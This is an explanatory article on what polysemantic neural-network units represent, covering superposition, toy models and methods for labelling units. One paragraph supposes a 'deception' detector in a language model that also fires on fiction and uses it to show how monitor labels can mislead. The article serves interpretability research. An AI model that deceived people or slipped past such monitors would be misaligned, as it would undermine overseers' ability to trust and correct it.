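# What does a neural network unit represent when it responds to several features?

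## What is the problem with saying what such a unit represents?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of an animal, through a very large number of small, similar calculations. Each calculation is carried out by a unit, or artificial neuron. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have often begun by asking what single units represent. The answer looks easy for units that respond to curves of a certain orientation and to little else. But many other units respond strongly to several things with no evident connection between them. These units are usually called polysemantic, and it is an open question what they represent, or whether they represent anything.

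The best-known example is in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) reports that unit 55 in mixed4e, one of the network's later layers, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

A unit in InceptionV1 receives numbers from units earlier in the network, multiplies each by a weight (a number that belongs to that one connection) and adds up the products. If the sum is positive, the unit passes it on; if the sum is negative, the unit passes on zero. The resulting number is the unit's activation, and to say that a unit responds strongly to cat faces is to say that its activation is high when the image contains one. Units come in layers. Those in the first layer compute from the pixels, those in each later layer compute from the layer before, and the last layer yields a score for every category. (InceptionV1 applies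 the same weights at many positions across the image, so "unit 55" strictly names a whole grid of copies, which specialists call a channel. Nothing below depends on this.)

The network's weights start out random, and training adjusts them. The training program gives the network a photograph with a known label, measures how far the scores are from the right answer, and changes each weight slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this many times with more photographs. The program measures error only at the output, so it has no correct value for unit 55 on a picture of a car. No programmer wrote down what the unit was for, as they might for a variable in ordinary code, so anyone who wants to know what it represents has to work it out afterwards.

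### Do cats and cars have something in common?

The unit may respond to a single property that cats and cars share. AISafety.info's introductory explainer *What are polysemantic neurons* gives sleekness as an example. If the unit responded to sleekness, a search for images that strongly activate it should also turn up other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets.

*Feature Visualization* (2017) describes a search of this kind. The method starts from random noise and changes the image step by step to raise the chosen unit's activation. Whatever appears in the finished image is there because it raised the activation, whereas a photograph from a dataset also contains things that merely appear alongside the cause. A single synthetic image may show only one of the things the unit responds to, so the method can produce several at once and penalise similarity between them. Researchers then compare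 the results with the real photographs that activate the unit most.

For some units this procedure does uncover a common property. The first picture for a unit in an earlier layer showed two eyes and some downward curves, as if the unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. But some of the varied pictures had no eyes, and their main common property was the texture of fur. One of the real photographs that activated the unit showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Another unit responded to balls of many kinds. For unit 55, however, the varied pictures showed cats, foxes and also cars. Olah and colleagues conclude that this unit responds to the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and "not some subtle shared feature".

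This is good evidence against any shared property that a person would recognise in the pictures, but weaker evidence against one that nobody would notice or have a word for, because the last step is always a person looking at images. *Feature Visualization* also warns that the penalty for resemblance can bring in unrelated details, such as stray eyes, or make the pictures differ in unnatural ways. The 2020 description leaves out the foxes, but if the unit responds to fox faces, even the cat part of the label is uncertain.

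Other image classifiers also have units like unit 55. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in 2024 in one called ResNet50. One unit responds to lipstick and wild boars, another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks, and a third to hedge mazes and toy terriers. Language models contain such units too. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an older experiment in which the language model GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 units of a smaller model, GPT-2. The explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 units, under 2 per cent. This suggests that units with a short, accurate description are rare, but it is not a count of polysemantic units, because GPT-4 may have missed good explanations for some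 units. The leading explanation for why training produces polysemantic units is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units.

### What the question asks

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that interpretability researchers use the word "feature" both for a part of the network and for a property of the input. *Zoom In* uses it in the first sense, for a function computed by a unit or by a direction (a weighted combination of the units in a layer). In the question about unit 55, a feature has to be a property of the input that a network may respond to, such as the presence of a cat face.

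Philosophers distinguish between the "vehicle" and the "content" of a representation. The vehicle is the physical or computational item that does the representing, and the content is what it represents. On a road sign, the painted metal is the vehicle, and the content is that the road bends ahead. If the road is actually straight, the sign is wrong, even if the metal is undamaged. The content therefore determines when the vehicle is correct and when it is in error. For InceptionV1, the candidate vehicle is unit 55 with a high activation, and the question is what content it has, if any.

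Engineers can often do without this standard. Landau and Keren (2026) observe in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that "representation" in machine learning usually means any internal encoding of data that a model can use, which is enough for building models. On the loosest version of the idea, described by Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) in *Use and usability*, a state represents whatever it carries information about, meaning whatever it statistically depends on, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Unit 55 would then represent cats, foxes and cars, and presumably whiskers and headlights too.

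The loose version leaves no room for error. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) lists the possibility of misrepresentation among its conditions on representation, and a stock example shows why. Someone looks out of the window at night, sees a cow and takes it for a horse. The mental state that normally goes with horses has now occurred in response to a cow. If that state represents horses, the person has made a mistake. But if a state represents whatever it responds to, then this one represents "horse, or cow at night", and the person has made no mistake, because a cow was there at night. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

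*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue for interpretability researchers, argues that a network unit representing only "horse" might look polysemantic merely because some of its responses are errors. Suppose a researcher records the activation of unit 55 for each of a million photographs. The data are compatible with the content "cat", in which case the high values for cars are errors. They are equally compatible with "car front", in which case the high values for cats are errors, and with "cat or car front", in which case there may be hardly any errors. Another million photographs would not settle which content is correct, because no activation is labelled as an error.

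The responses to cars could be mistakes even though they are strong and regular. Baker and colleagues mention an animal with a state that represents a nearby predator and that occurs far too readily, because fleeing needlessly does little harm, whereas failing to flee may be fatal. The state could still represent a predator even if most of its occurrences were false alarms.

So something besides the responses must determine which of them are errors. One candidate is the task being performed, which Baker and colleagues illustrate with the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain that responds to faces. Suppose it responds in the same way to electrical outlets that look like faces. Going by information alone, the region represents "face or face-like object" and makes no error. But if its task is to identify other people, the same response to an outlet is a misrepresentation. A reader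 who commented on the dialogue proposed a different candidate, the observer's predictions. If someone in the "horse" state expects to see a horse when they switch on a torch, and they see a cow, they were wrong in the ordinary sense. If they expected either animal, the state meant "horse or cow at night". Philosophical theories of content are attempts to explain which facts of this sort determine what counts as an error, and why.

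### Five answers

At least five answers are possible for a unit such as 55.

1. The unit has one content that covers all the cases, but an unfamiliar one. *Polysemanticity is a misnomer* suggests this for many units in language models, and compares them with the English word "gate", which might seem to have several meanings to people with separate concepts of a gate for walkers and a gate for vehicles.

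2. The unit has a disjunctive content, "cat face, or cat leg, or car front". It is correct whenever any one of these is present and in error only when none is.

3. The unit has several contents at once, each with its own standard, so that a response to a car is correct by one of them and mistaken by another. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) offers a practical counterpart, a method that can attach several descriptions to a unit where earlier methods assumed one.

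4. The content belongs to patterns of activation across many units, and a single unit has none of its own, much as a single letter has no meaning in most words. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* holds that vehicles are not in general individual units, and reports a suggestion by the philosopher Nicholas Shea that they may be sets of points in the space of a group's joint activations.

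5. There is no fact of the matter. Several attributions fit everything there is to know about the network equally well, and the choice between them is one of convenience.

### What hangs on the answer

Interpretability researchers label units to predict what a model will do and to change it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, sets out what would justify labelling a unit in a language model "blue". The unit's activation should be high when the word "blue" occurs and close to zero otherwise, and raising or lowering the activation by hand should push the model's output towards or away from blue-related ideas. The first two conditions allow the label to be used for prediction, and the third allows it to guide intervention. The survey also uses both kinds of condition to define a polysemantic unit, which must respond strongly to two distinct concepts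 and affect behaviour associated with both when its activation is changed.

If an engineer labelled unit 55 "cat face" and fixed its activation at zero to stop InceptionV1 from classifying pictures as cats, the change would probably also affect how the network handles cars. Connections between such units are harder still to interpret. Olah and colleagues note that if a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can consider individually. They argue that anyone who claims to understand a small part of a network should be able to predict what will change when someone edits the weights.

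What such an engineer should do depends on which of the five answers is right. If the unit's content is disjunctive, she only needs a longer label. If patterns of activity across units carry the content, she should intervene on a direction instead of the single unit. If there is no fact of the matter about what the unit represents, she can keep whichever label predicts best for her purpose and stop asking whether it is the true one. Williams and colleagues give similar advice about how to divide a network into parts. Even the right answer would not give her full control. Barez and colleagues caution that an intervention on a mechanism may fail to carry over to another task or model, even when researchers have identified the mechanism and confirmed its causal role.

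Two labels can also lead to the same predictions but call for different repairs. Suppose researchers find a vehicle in a language model, label it "deception", and use it as an alarm, which is one of the hopes for interpretability that Williams and colleagues discuss. Suppose the alarm also goes off whenever the model writes fiction. If the vehicle represents deception, it is misrepresenting the fiction, and the model needs fixing. If it represents "saying something untrue", which includes lies, stories and jokes, it has been correct every time, and the researchers have mislabelled it.

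## Why do trained networks contain units that respond to several features?

The leading explanation is that a photograph or a sentence has far more properties worth detecting than a layer has units. A network that tracks extra features may make fewer errors, even if those features have to share units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to test this. They invented the features, so they could check exactly which ones a trained network had stored, and how. In superposition, a network stores its features as directions that are not quite perpendicular.

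### How features can share units

The activations of a layer with two units are two numbers, which can be plotted as a point on a plane. Each feature that is present moves this point in a certain direction. A feature with a unit to itself moves it along that unit's axis, and a feature spread over both units moves it at an angle to both axes. If several features are present, their effects add up.

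A later unit can detect a feature by measuring how far the point lies in that feature's direction, which takes only the usual weighted sum. If two directions are perpendicular, moving the point along one does not change the measurement along the other. But a plane has at most two mutually perpendicular directions, and a layer of *m* units has at most *m*. With more features than that, some measurements are also affected by other features, which is called interference.

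Interference is less of a problem in large layers, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units. Interference is also limited because most features are sparse, meaning that they are absent from most inputs, so two of them seldom occur together. For example, few positions in an image contain a dog's head. When a feature is absent, the cut-off that turns negative sums into zero removes negative interference from its measurement, and a threshold can remove small positive interference. Features that are present together can still distort one another's measurements.

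*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two features in one unit. Each feature is present with probability *p*, independently of the other. The first sets the unit to +1 and the second sets it to −1. One readout takes the positive part of the activation and the other takes the negative part. Both readouts are right unless the two features occur together, when they cancel and the network misses both. This happens with probability *p*², so the expected squared error is 2*p*². If the network reserved the unit for the first feature and ignored the second, the error would be *p*. Sharing is therefore better whenever *p* is below one half, and at *p* = 0.01 its error is fifty times smaller. Without the readouts' cut-off at zero, even the best readout would leave at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare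 the features are.

### Five features in two units

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to store five features in two units. When the features were equally important and each was present in 5 per cent of inputs, their directions formed a regular pentagon. The arithmetic is easy to follow if each direction has length 1 and each feature is either absent or fully present. (In the experiments, a feature that was present had a random value between 0 and 1.)

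Suppose the five features lie at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. The measurement of one feature along another's direction is the cosine of the angle between them. This is 1 for the feature itself, 0.309 for its two neighbours and −0.809 for the other two. Each readout subtracts a threshold of 0.309 from its measurement and sets negative results to zero.

| Feature | Angle | Push on first unit | Push on second unit | Readout if only 1 is present | Readout if 2 and 5 are present |
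|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 0 | 0.691 | 0.309 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.309 | 0.951 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.809 | 0.588 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.809 | −0.588 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.309 | −0.951 | 0 | 0 |

When feature 1 is active alone, only its own readout is nonzero after the threshold, which reduces it from 1 to 0.691. The trained networks compensate for such reductions with slightly longer directions.

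Features 2 and 5 together are a different matter. Their pushes on the second unit cancel, and their pushes on the first add up to 0.618, so the point lies exactly in the direction of feature 1. The readout for feature 1 is 0.618 − 0.309 = 0.309, although feature 1 is absent. The measurement for feature 2 is 1 − 0.809 = 0.191, which is below the threshold, and the same goes for feature 5. The network has missed both features that were present and has a positive readout for one that was not. (Whether this is a misrepresentation depends on what the direction represents, if anything.)

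Neighbouring features do not have this problem. If features 1 and 2 occur together, each has a readout of 1.309 − 0.309 = 1, and the other three readouts are zero. So only the five non-neighbouring pairs, out of ten possible pairs, are read wrongly. If each feature is present in 5 per cent of inputs, the readouts pick out the wrong set of features in about 1 per cent of inputs. A network that gave two features a unit each and dropped the other three would do so in about 14 per cent. The pentagon also has the smallest possible total overlap for five directions in a plane. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the sum of the squared overlaps between directions of length 1. For five directions in a plane the bound is 7.5, and the pentagon meets it exactly.

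The first unit in this network is polysemantic. Feature 1 drives it strongly, features 2 and 5 drive it weakly, and features 3 and 4 push it below zero. But this profile is arbitrary. Rotating the whole pentagon by 18 degrees leaves every readout the same, yet the first unit then responds to feature 1 (0.951) and feature 5 (0.588) and not at all to feature 2. Elhage and colleagues point out that any such rotation leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. The behaviour depends on the angles between the feature directions rather than the position of the axes.

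### What the experiments varied

In the main series of experiments, networks compressed twenty features into five units and then reconstructed them. In training, errors on each feature counted 0.7 times as much as errors on the one before it. Networks with no cut-off at zero always stored the five most important features and dropped the rest. Networks with a cut-off at the output did the same when every feature was always present. As the features became sparser, these networks stored more of them, at first as pairs pointing in opposite directions. Superposition began with the less important features, and in the sparsest data it included every feature.

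A second experiment gave a network one unit for two features and varied the features' sparsity and relative importance. The network either dropped the second feature, gave it the unit to itself, or stored both features so that they pushed the unit in opposite directions, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes. Tom McGrath, a DeepMind researcher who commented on the work, solved this case exactly. He also found that if both features are common and important, both may push the unit in the same direction, so that its activation no longer distinguishes them. Such a unit is closer to an "A or B" detector than any unit in the pentagon.

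*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) analyses a different toy network and finds a similar division. Important features get a dimension of their own, unimportant ones get none, and those in between may share. Sharing benefits that network only if a feature's kurtosis, a measure of how much of its variation comes from rare extreme values, is above 3. A feature that is simply present or absent meets this condition if it is present in fewer than about 21 per cent of inputs or more than about 79 per cent.

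Which features share a unit also depends on which ones occur together. Elhage and colleagues found that networks tended to assign perpendicular directions to features that always occurred together and opposite directions to features that never did. Cat faces and car fronts seldom appear in the same part of a photograph, so storing them together would cause little interference.

The networks described so far don't explain why some units respond to only one feature, because their axes had no special role. Elhage and colleagues added a cut-off at zero to the hidden units. The cut-off applies to each unit's sum separately, which makes features tend to line up with units, and the network is then said to have a privileged basis. In a network with ten features and five such units, every unit was monosemantic when features were present in at least half of the inputs. When features were present in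 only 5 to 8 per cent, the network stored eight of them and every unit was polysemantic.

Larger networks, with 100 features and 40 units, were trained to compute the absolute value of each feature instead of just storing it. At moderate sparsity, they contained some units that responded to one feature and others that responded to several. The most important features mostly had their own units, while less important features shared them. Many units had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others, so they would look monosemantic if someone examined only their strongest activations. Researchers had already noticed units like this in language models.

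Teams at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results, although the Redwood team found that the boundaries between outcomes depended considerably on the activation function. The results also fit the observation that polysemantic units are more common in the later layers of InceptionV1. Those layers respond to more complex features, such as floppy ears, which are rarer than edges. Elhage and colleagues expect superposition to occur in real networks, but they are much less sure that the pentagons and other shapes will.

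### Polysemantic units without superposition

A polysemantic unit does not imply superposition, because a unit can respond to several features even when the network has enough units to give each feature its own. Suppose two features lie along the axes of two units, and we then rotate both feature directions by 45 degrees. Each unit now responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, and rotating them back recovers both features fully. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the directions instead of the units. The directions must overlap, and a single decoder must be able to recover each feature to a stated accuracy. The two rotated features are not in superposition because their directions do not overlap.

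This kind of misalignment is unsurprising when nothing in a layer favours aligning features with units. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) argues that it is meaningless to call the axes of such layers neurons. Applying a cut-off to each unit makes alignment more likely but does not guarantee it. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* makes the same point about the activation functions in language models.

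Sometimes a unit responds to several features because the calculation uses a combination of them. Suppose a network has to multiply two quantities, *x* and *y*. It has no operation for multiplying two inputs, but it can approximate squares with several units that switch on at different values, and *xy* equals ((*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)²)/4. Some of its units will then respond to *x* + *y*. A researcher who varies one quantity at a time will see such a unit respond to two seemingly unrelated things, even though the network has plenty of units to represent the two quantities separately. One could equally say that the unit responds to one property, the sum, and that the researcher started with the wrong list of features.

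Other codes have no separate direction for each feature. Elhage and colleagues describe four units that identify sixteen coloured shapes by binary number, with each unit as one digit. Each unit is on for eight of the shapes, which need not have anything in common. Elhage and colleagues count this as superposition because there are more shapes than units. That classification is debatable, because the code works for only one shape at a time and resembles a catalogue number more than a sum of features. Real networks also contain some codes that do not use one direction per feature. Shi and colleagues cite work from 2025 and 2026 on language models in which some concepts occupy several dimensions and some quantities vary along a curve.

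### Accidents of the starting weights

Chance can also produce polysemantic units, even when a network has at least as many units as features and could give each feature its own. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) studies this in toy networks and calls it incidental polysemanticity.

At the start of training, each feature has a small random weight to every unit. Reducing the error makes these weights grow in proportion to their size. Training in this experiment also included a penalty that shrinks every weight by the same fixed amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones disappear, until each feature has a substantial weight to only one unit, usually the one where its weight started largest.

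At the start of training, two features sometimes have their largest weights on the same unit. With *m* units, the chance of this for any given pair is 1/*m*. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere and training removes one of them from the unit. If the signs are opposite, one feature pushes the unit up and the other pushes it down. The cut-off at the output then removes the interference, so both features stay. Half of these pairs have opposite signs, so *n* features should produce about *n*²/(4*m*) polysemantic units. For 256 features, that is 64 polysemantic units in a network of 256 units and 4 in a network of 4,096. Experiments over this range agreed well with the formula.

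Here, a solution with separate units would have had exactly the same error as one with shared units. Sharing does not increase the error partly because each training input contained a single feature. If the two features had often occurred together, they would have cancelled, and separating them would have reduced the error. The shared units also tell their two features apart by sign, whereas unit 55 passes on only positive values and responds positively to both cats and cars. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* mentions another possible cause, the random noise that some training methods add. Such noise may lead a network to store features redundantly, which can make units polysemantic.

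*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) had already shown how much can depend on the course of training. Its networks had 1,024 units and were trained to recover 512 features that had been compressed into 64 numbers. On average, eight features were present at a time. The paper called a unit monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9 per cent of the unit's total response to all 512 features, presented one at a time.

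Jermyn and colleagues trained the same network at different learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each step. The final error was the same each time, but the number of monosemantic units varied widely. At the highest rate, 503 features had one monosemantic unit each, five had two, and the remaining four had units that were nearly monosemantic. At low rates, many units responded to a large fraction of the features, and the researchers could not work out the method these networks used.

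The monosemantic units all had a moderately negative bias. A bias is a constant added to the sum of a unit's inputs, and a negative one acts as a threshold. So Jermyn and colleagues started every bias at about −1. Training could not begin because no unit was active, so they let the biases drift slowly towards zero until some units became active. With this change, networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, and their error was slightly lower. About 64 highly polysemantic units still remained. These were useful, mainly because they adjusted the confidence of the output when a feature was only weakly present.

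The result was less clear-cut when the networks had to compute absolute values. In that task, more monosemantic networks had lower errors, but a negative starting bias was not enough to produce them reliably. A highly polysemantic network was a worse solution in which training had got stuck. However, all these networks had more units than features, which is probably not true of a large language model. When networks had fewer units than features, some features had their own units and others shared units.

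### Which cause applies to a real network?

Work since 2025 has made it harder to infer superposition from a unit's responses. Shi and colleagues conclude that the cause of polysemantic responses cannot be determined from the responses alone. To demonstrate superposition, researchers must show that the feature directions overlap and that the layer holds more recoverable features than it has dimensions. This is straightforward in the toy networks because the features are known. In a trained language model, researchers must first estimate the features, often with sparse autoencoders, and the estimates depend on the method.

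Some apparent cases of polysemanticity may not involve unrelated features. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that earlier studies did not check whether the inputs that activate a language-model unit contain the same word. A unit that responds to "bank" in sentences about money and in sentences about rivers might be responding to the word itself, which would make it monosemantic. This could inflate the count of polysemantic units in language models, but it cannot explain such units in image classifiers.

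The amount of superposition depends on training settings as well as on the data and the size of the network. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that, in toy networks with 1,000 features, it changed with weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each training step. Shi and colleagues also report work from 2026 in which features that often occur together help to reconstruct one another. Overlap between these features is then useful in itself, whereas Elhage and colleagues had treated overlap mainly as a drawback.

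One could retrain InceptionV1 from different starting weights and see whether a single unit again responds to both cats and cars, as unit 55 does. If the pairing kept recurring, something in the data or the task would probably favour it. If it did not, sharing a unit might still be useful. For example, when two units store five equally common and equally important features, the features can be arranged around a pentagon in twelve different orders, all with the same average error. Storing all five is a compromise that reduces the error, but which features become neighbours is an accident of the starting weights. In the networks of Lecomte and colleagues, the sharing itself was an accident. Even a complete list of what a unit responds to therefore would not show whether its response to cars ever helped the network, and on some theories of content that affects what the unit represents.

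## How do researchers find out what a unit responds to, and how reliable are the answers?

With a real network, unlike the toy ones, researchers have to use a sample of inputs to guess what a unit responds to, and then test the guess.

### Looking at the strongest responses

Researchers usually start by running a large collection of texts or images through the network, recording the unit's activation for each, and looking at the ten or twenty inputs with the highest values. If these inputs have something in common, that is the first guess at what the unit responds to.

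Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, compared the sentences that most strongly activated units in BERT, a Google language model, across several collections of text. BERT's last layer produces 768 numbers for each sentence, and they treated each number as a unit. For unit 221, the top sentences from the question website Quora included several about the meaning of a song. The top sentences from Wikipedia included reports of historical events that began with a date, and those from novels included descriptions of people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have found a clear answer that the other two contradicted.

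Unit 221 was not unusual, as units had on average 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. The patterns seem mostly real, because annotators who did not know how the researchers had chosen the sentences rarely found patterns in random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets of ten sentences that activated a unit most strongly, but in only 14 per cent of the sets drawn at random. Randomly chosen directions also produced patterns in 82 per cent of cases, so a readable pattern was not evidence that a unit had a special role.

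Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so they form clusters, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region. The sentences furthest out in any direction therefore tend to come from the same cluster and resemble each other, even if the direction is unrelated to what they have in common. In another collection, a different cluster lies furthest out. The annotators also differed in how often they saw patterns, from about one for every two sets to more than three for every two.

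Some relationships between units and words held in all four collections. The researchers sorted each collection into five groups by a unit's activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from one group to the next. It did for 23 to 30 per cent of unit-word pairs in any single collection, and for 1.9 per cent in all four, which is still far more than chance would produce. The words that showed this pattern most often were common ones such as "can" and "are", which a person looking at ten sentences would hardly notice.

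BERT is a slightly unfair test for units because nothing in that layer favours units over other directions. The result for random directions may not carry over to layers that do favour units (those with a privileged basis). However, a unit's strongest responses can be misleading in those layers too. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) describe a unit in such a layer of Pythia, a family of open language models. It responded to many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors". But when they ran ten billion tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model, 16 of the 20 strongest responses were to the same token in German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who looked only at those 20 responses would have concluded that the unit detects a few German words.

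A unit that responds to several features can therefore seem to respond to only one, for two reasons. First, if its activation reaches 10 for one feature and 6 for another, examples of the first feature will fill the top twenty places in a large enough collection. Second, if the collection contains no examples of the other feature, examining weaker activations will not help. For example, the cat-and-car unit would look like a cat detector to someone who tested it only on photographs of pets. The slides for *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* call this false impression an "illusion of monosemanticity".

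Synthesising an input, as *Feature Visualization* does, avoids gaps in the collection, but the search still aims for maximum activation and can miss whatever activates the unit more weakly. Synthesis is also harder with text because words, unlike pixel values, cannot be adjusted in small steps. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) mentions one attempt from 2018, on a small model that combined images and language.

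### Asking a language model for a description

Looking at examples by hand is too slow for a network with hundreds of thousands of units. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated the work in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the GPT-2 experiment mentioned earlier. GPT-4 read text excerpts along with a unit's activations and wrote a short description of the unit. A language model then predicted the activation on each token from the description alone, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and actual values. Few descriptions scored well, and OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement, which AI Singapore (2024) reposted under the same title, that people wrote better ones.

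Even descriptions with high scores often failed to match what the units responded to. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined 300 of the roughly 1,700 units whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. They tested whether each unit responded to phrases that fitted its description, and whether text that activated the unit fitted the description. On average, the units responded to 64 per cent of the phrases that fitted, and only 50 per cent of the text that activated them fitted. For example, a unit labelled "years, specifically four-digit years" responded to 1959 and to part of a sentence about revamping a website, but not to 2003.

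The original score missed such errors because it used only ten excerpts per unit, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a unit responds to "2000", but GPT-4 describes it as responding to "2000" and "2001". The mistake shows up only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance of catching the mistake is about 0.5%. EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, makes a similar criticism and gives the example of a response to "stop" that occurs only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, but this kind of scoring penalises it too little.

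Huang and colleagues' test was strict in counting any activation above zero as a response. A description could be right about a unit's strong responses and still fail because of its weak ones. The descriptions were still informative about their own units, since they predicted practically nothing when Huang and colleagues paired them with random units.

Some descriptions were too vague to test properly. More than 30 per cent of them contained the phrase "related to". One read "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the unit should respond to a question mark. A vague description can make a unit that responds to several unrelated things look as if it had one meaning.

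### Several descriptions for one unit

PRISM, the method in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, first runs excerpts of web text through the model and selects 1,000 from across the top 1 per cent of the unit's activation range, not just those with the highest values. A second model turns each excerpt into a list of numbers, so that excerpts with similar meanings have similar lists, and a clustering algorithm sorts the excerpts into five groups. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, then reads the twenty strongest excerpts in each group, with the most activating tokens marked, and writes one description per group of what they share.

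To score a description, the researchers have Gemini write ten new texts that fit it, then run these through the model along with 1,000 random texts. The score is the probability that a text written to fit the description activates the unit more than a random text does, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Unlike the method of Bills and colleagues, this doesn't require a model to predict the activations.

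The main comparison covered 60 units from GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. The further tests on the same model are just as informative:

| Descriptions of each unit | Score of the best one | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| One, by the method of Bills and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| One, by PRISM | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Three, by PRISM | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Five, by PRISM | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Ten, by PRISM | 0.88 | 0.61 |
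| Five that PRISM wrote for other units | 0.65 | 0.52 |

PRISM scored 0.85 against the older method's 0.64, but PRISM's score is for the best of five descriptions, while the older method gave only one. The last row shows how much picking the best of five can raise a score. Five descriptions borrowed from other units were barely better than chance on average, yet the best of them scored as well as the older method's description. With one description each, PRISM leads by 0.75 to 0.64, but the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap. On 60 units from a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, the best of PRISM's five descriptions scored 0.71, while their average was 0.52. A rival method with one description per unit scored 0.55.

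PRISM's descriptions clearly capture something about the units, since their average score on GPT-2 XL is well above that of borrowed descriptions. But the scores alone don't show that the units have several separate meanings. The scores also depend on which language model writes the test texts. When three other models wrote them, the score for the best of PRISM's five descriptions fell to between 0.58 and 0.71. The older method's scores also fell, and PRISM still scored higher with each model. For the latents of sparse autoencoders, PRISM had no clear advantage over the rival method.

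OpenAI had listed one unit as possibly monosemantic, but PRISM gave it several descriptions, including numbers and periods of time, personal experiences or opinions, and "a" or "an" before certain nouns. All three scored at least 0.98. High scores on these seemingly different descriptions may not mean that the unit responds to three features. The test averages the unit's activation over a whole text, and personal stories may contain many phrases like "a year" or "a friend", so a unit that responded only to such phrases might score well on all three.

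PRISM also cannot count a unit's meanings, because the researcher sets the number of groups in advance. It measures how similar the five descriptions are, and this measure broadly agreed with human ratings in a small study with seven people and eight cases. But a high score shows only that texts of the described kind activate the unit, not that the five descriptions cover everything that activates it. Weaker responses are especially hard to describe. When the researchers took excerpts from the lowest quarter of the range, the best description scored 0.69, only slightly higher than the best of five borrowed descriptions.

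### Starting from the feature

Probing starts with a feature instead of a unit. A researcher labels many inputs by whether the feature is present, then trains a simple classifier (the probe) to predict the label from the network's activations. Ordinary probes may use a whole layer, but Gurnee and colleagues limited theirs to a small number of units, sometimes just one, to identify the units most closely tied to the feature. They did this for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models.

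A probe's success depends heavily on the inputs that lack the feature. Suppose researchers are looking for a unit that responds to politicians' names. If the other inputs are random words, a unit that responds to any person's name will look like a politician unit. If the other inputs are names of people who aren't politicians, a unit that responds to politics in general will look like a politician unit.

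Gurnee and colleagues found a unit that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers. It scored above 0.95 out of 1 on a measure that is high only when a unit responds to most titles and little else. But in ordinary text, paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest were for section titles. A test can miss this kind of overlap if it includes too few examples of the second feature. Suppose one token in a thousand belongs to a paper title and one in a thousand to a section title, and a unit responds equally to both. A test with 1,000 tokens from paper titles and 1,000 random other tokens will include about one from a section title, so the unit will look almost perfect even though half of its responses in ordinary text are to section titles.

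In this case a broader label, "title", solves the problem. Other units are harder to name. One responded to every passive verb, but also to neighbouring prepositions and to past participles in certain clauses. It could represent several features, or a single one that English grammar has no word for. A probe cannot distinguish these possibilities, because it only measures how well a unit matches a category the researcher already had.

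Probes that need several units are ambiguous in another way. If three units identify living female footballers only together, the feature may be in superposition, or the network may have one unit for being alive, one for being female and one for football, each easy to interpret.

### Changing the activation

To learn what a unit's activation does, and not only what accompanies it, researchers change the activation and watch the output. Gurnee and colleagues found units that were active almost only in French text, and kept one at zero. In the smallest model, with about 12,000 units, this raised the prediction error on French text by 8 per cent and barely affected other languages. In the largest, with about 524,000 units, keeping one such unit at zero raised the error by only 0.2 per cent. Other units in the larger model may have much the same effect, in which case the small increase doesn't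 show that the label "French" is wrong.

The researchers do not claim that even the French unit has only one meaning. It also responded to French names in text in other languages, and they would have to search billions of tokens to rule out another, very rare feature.

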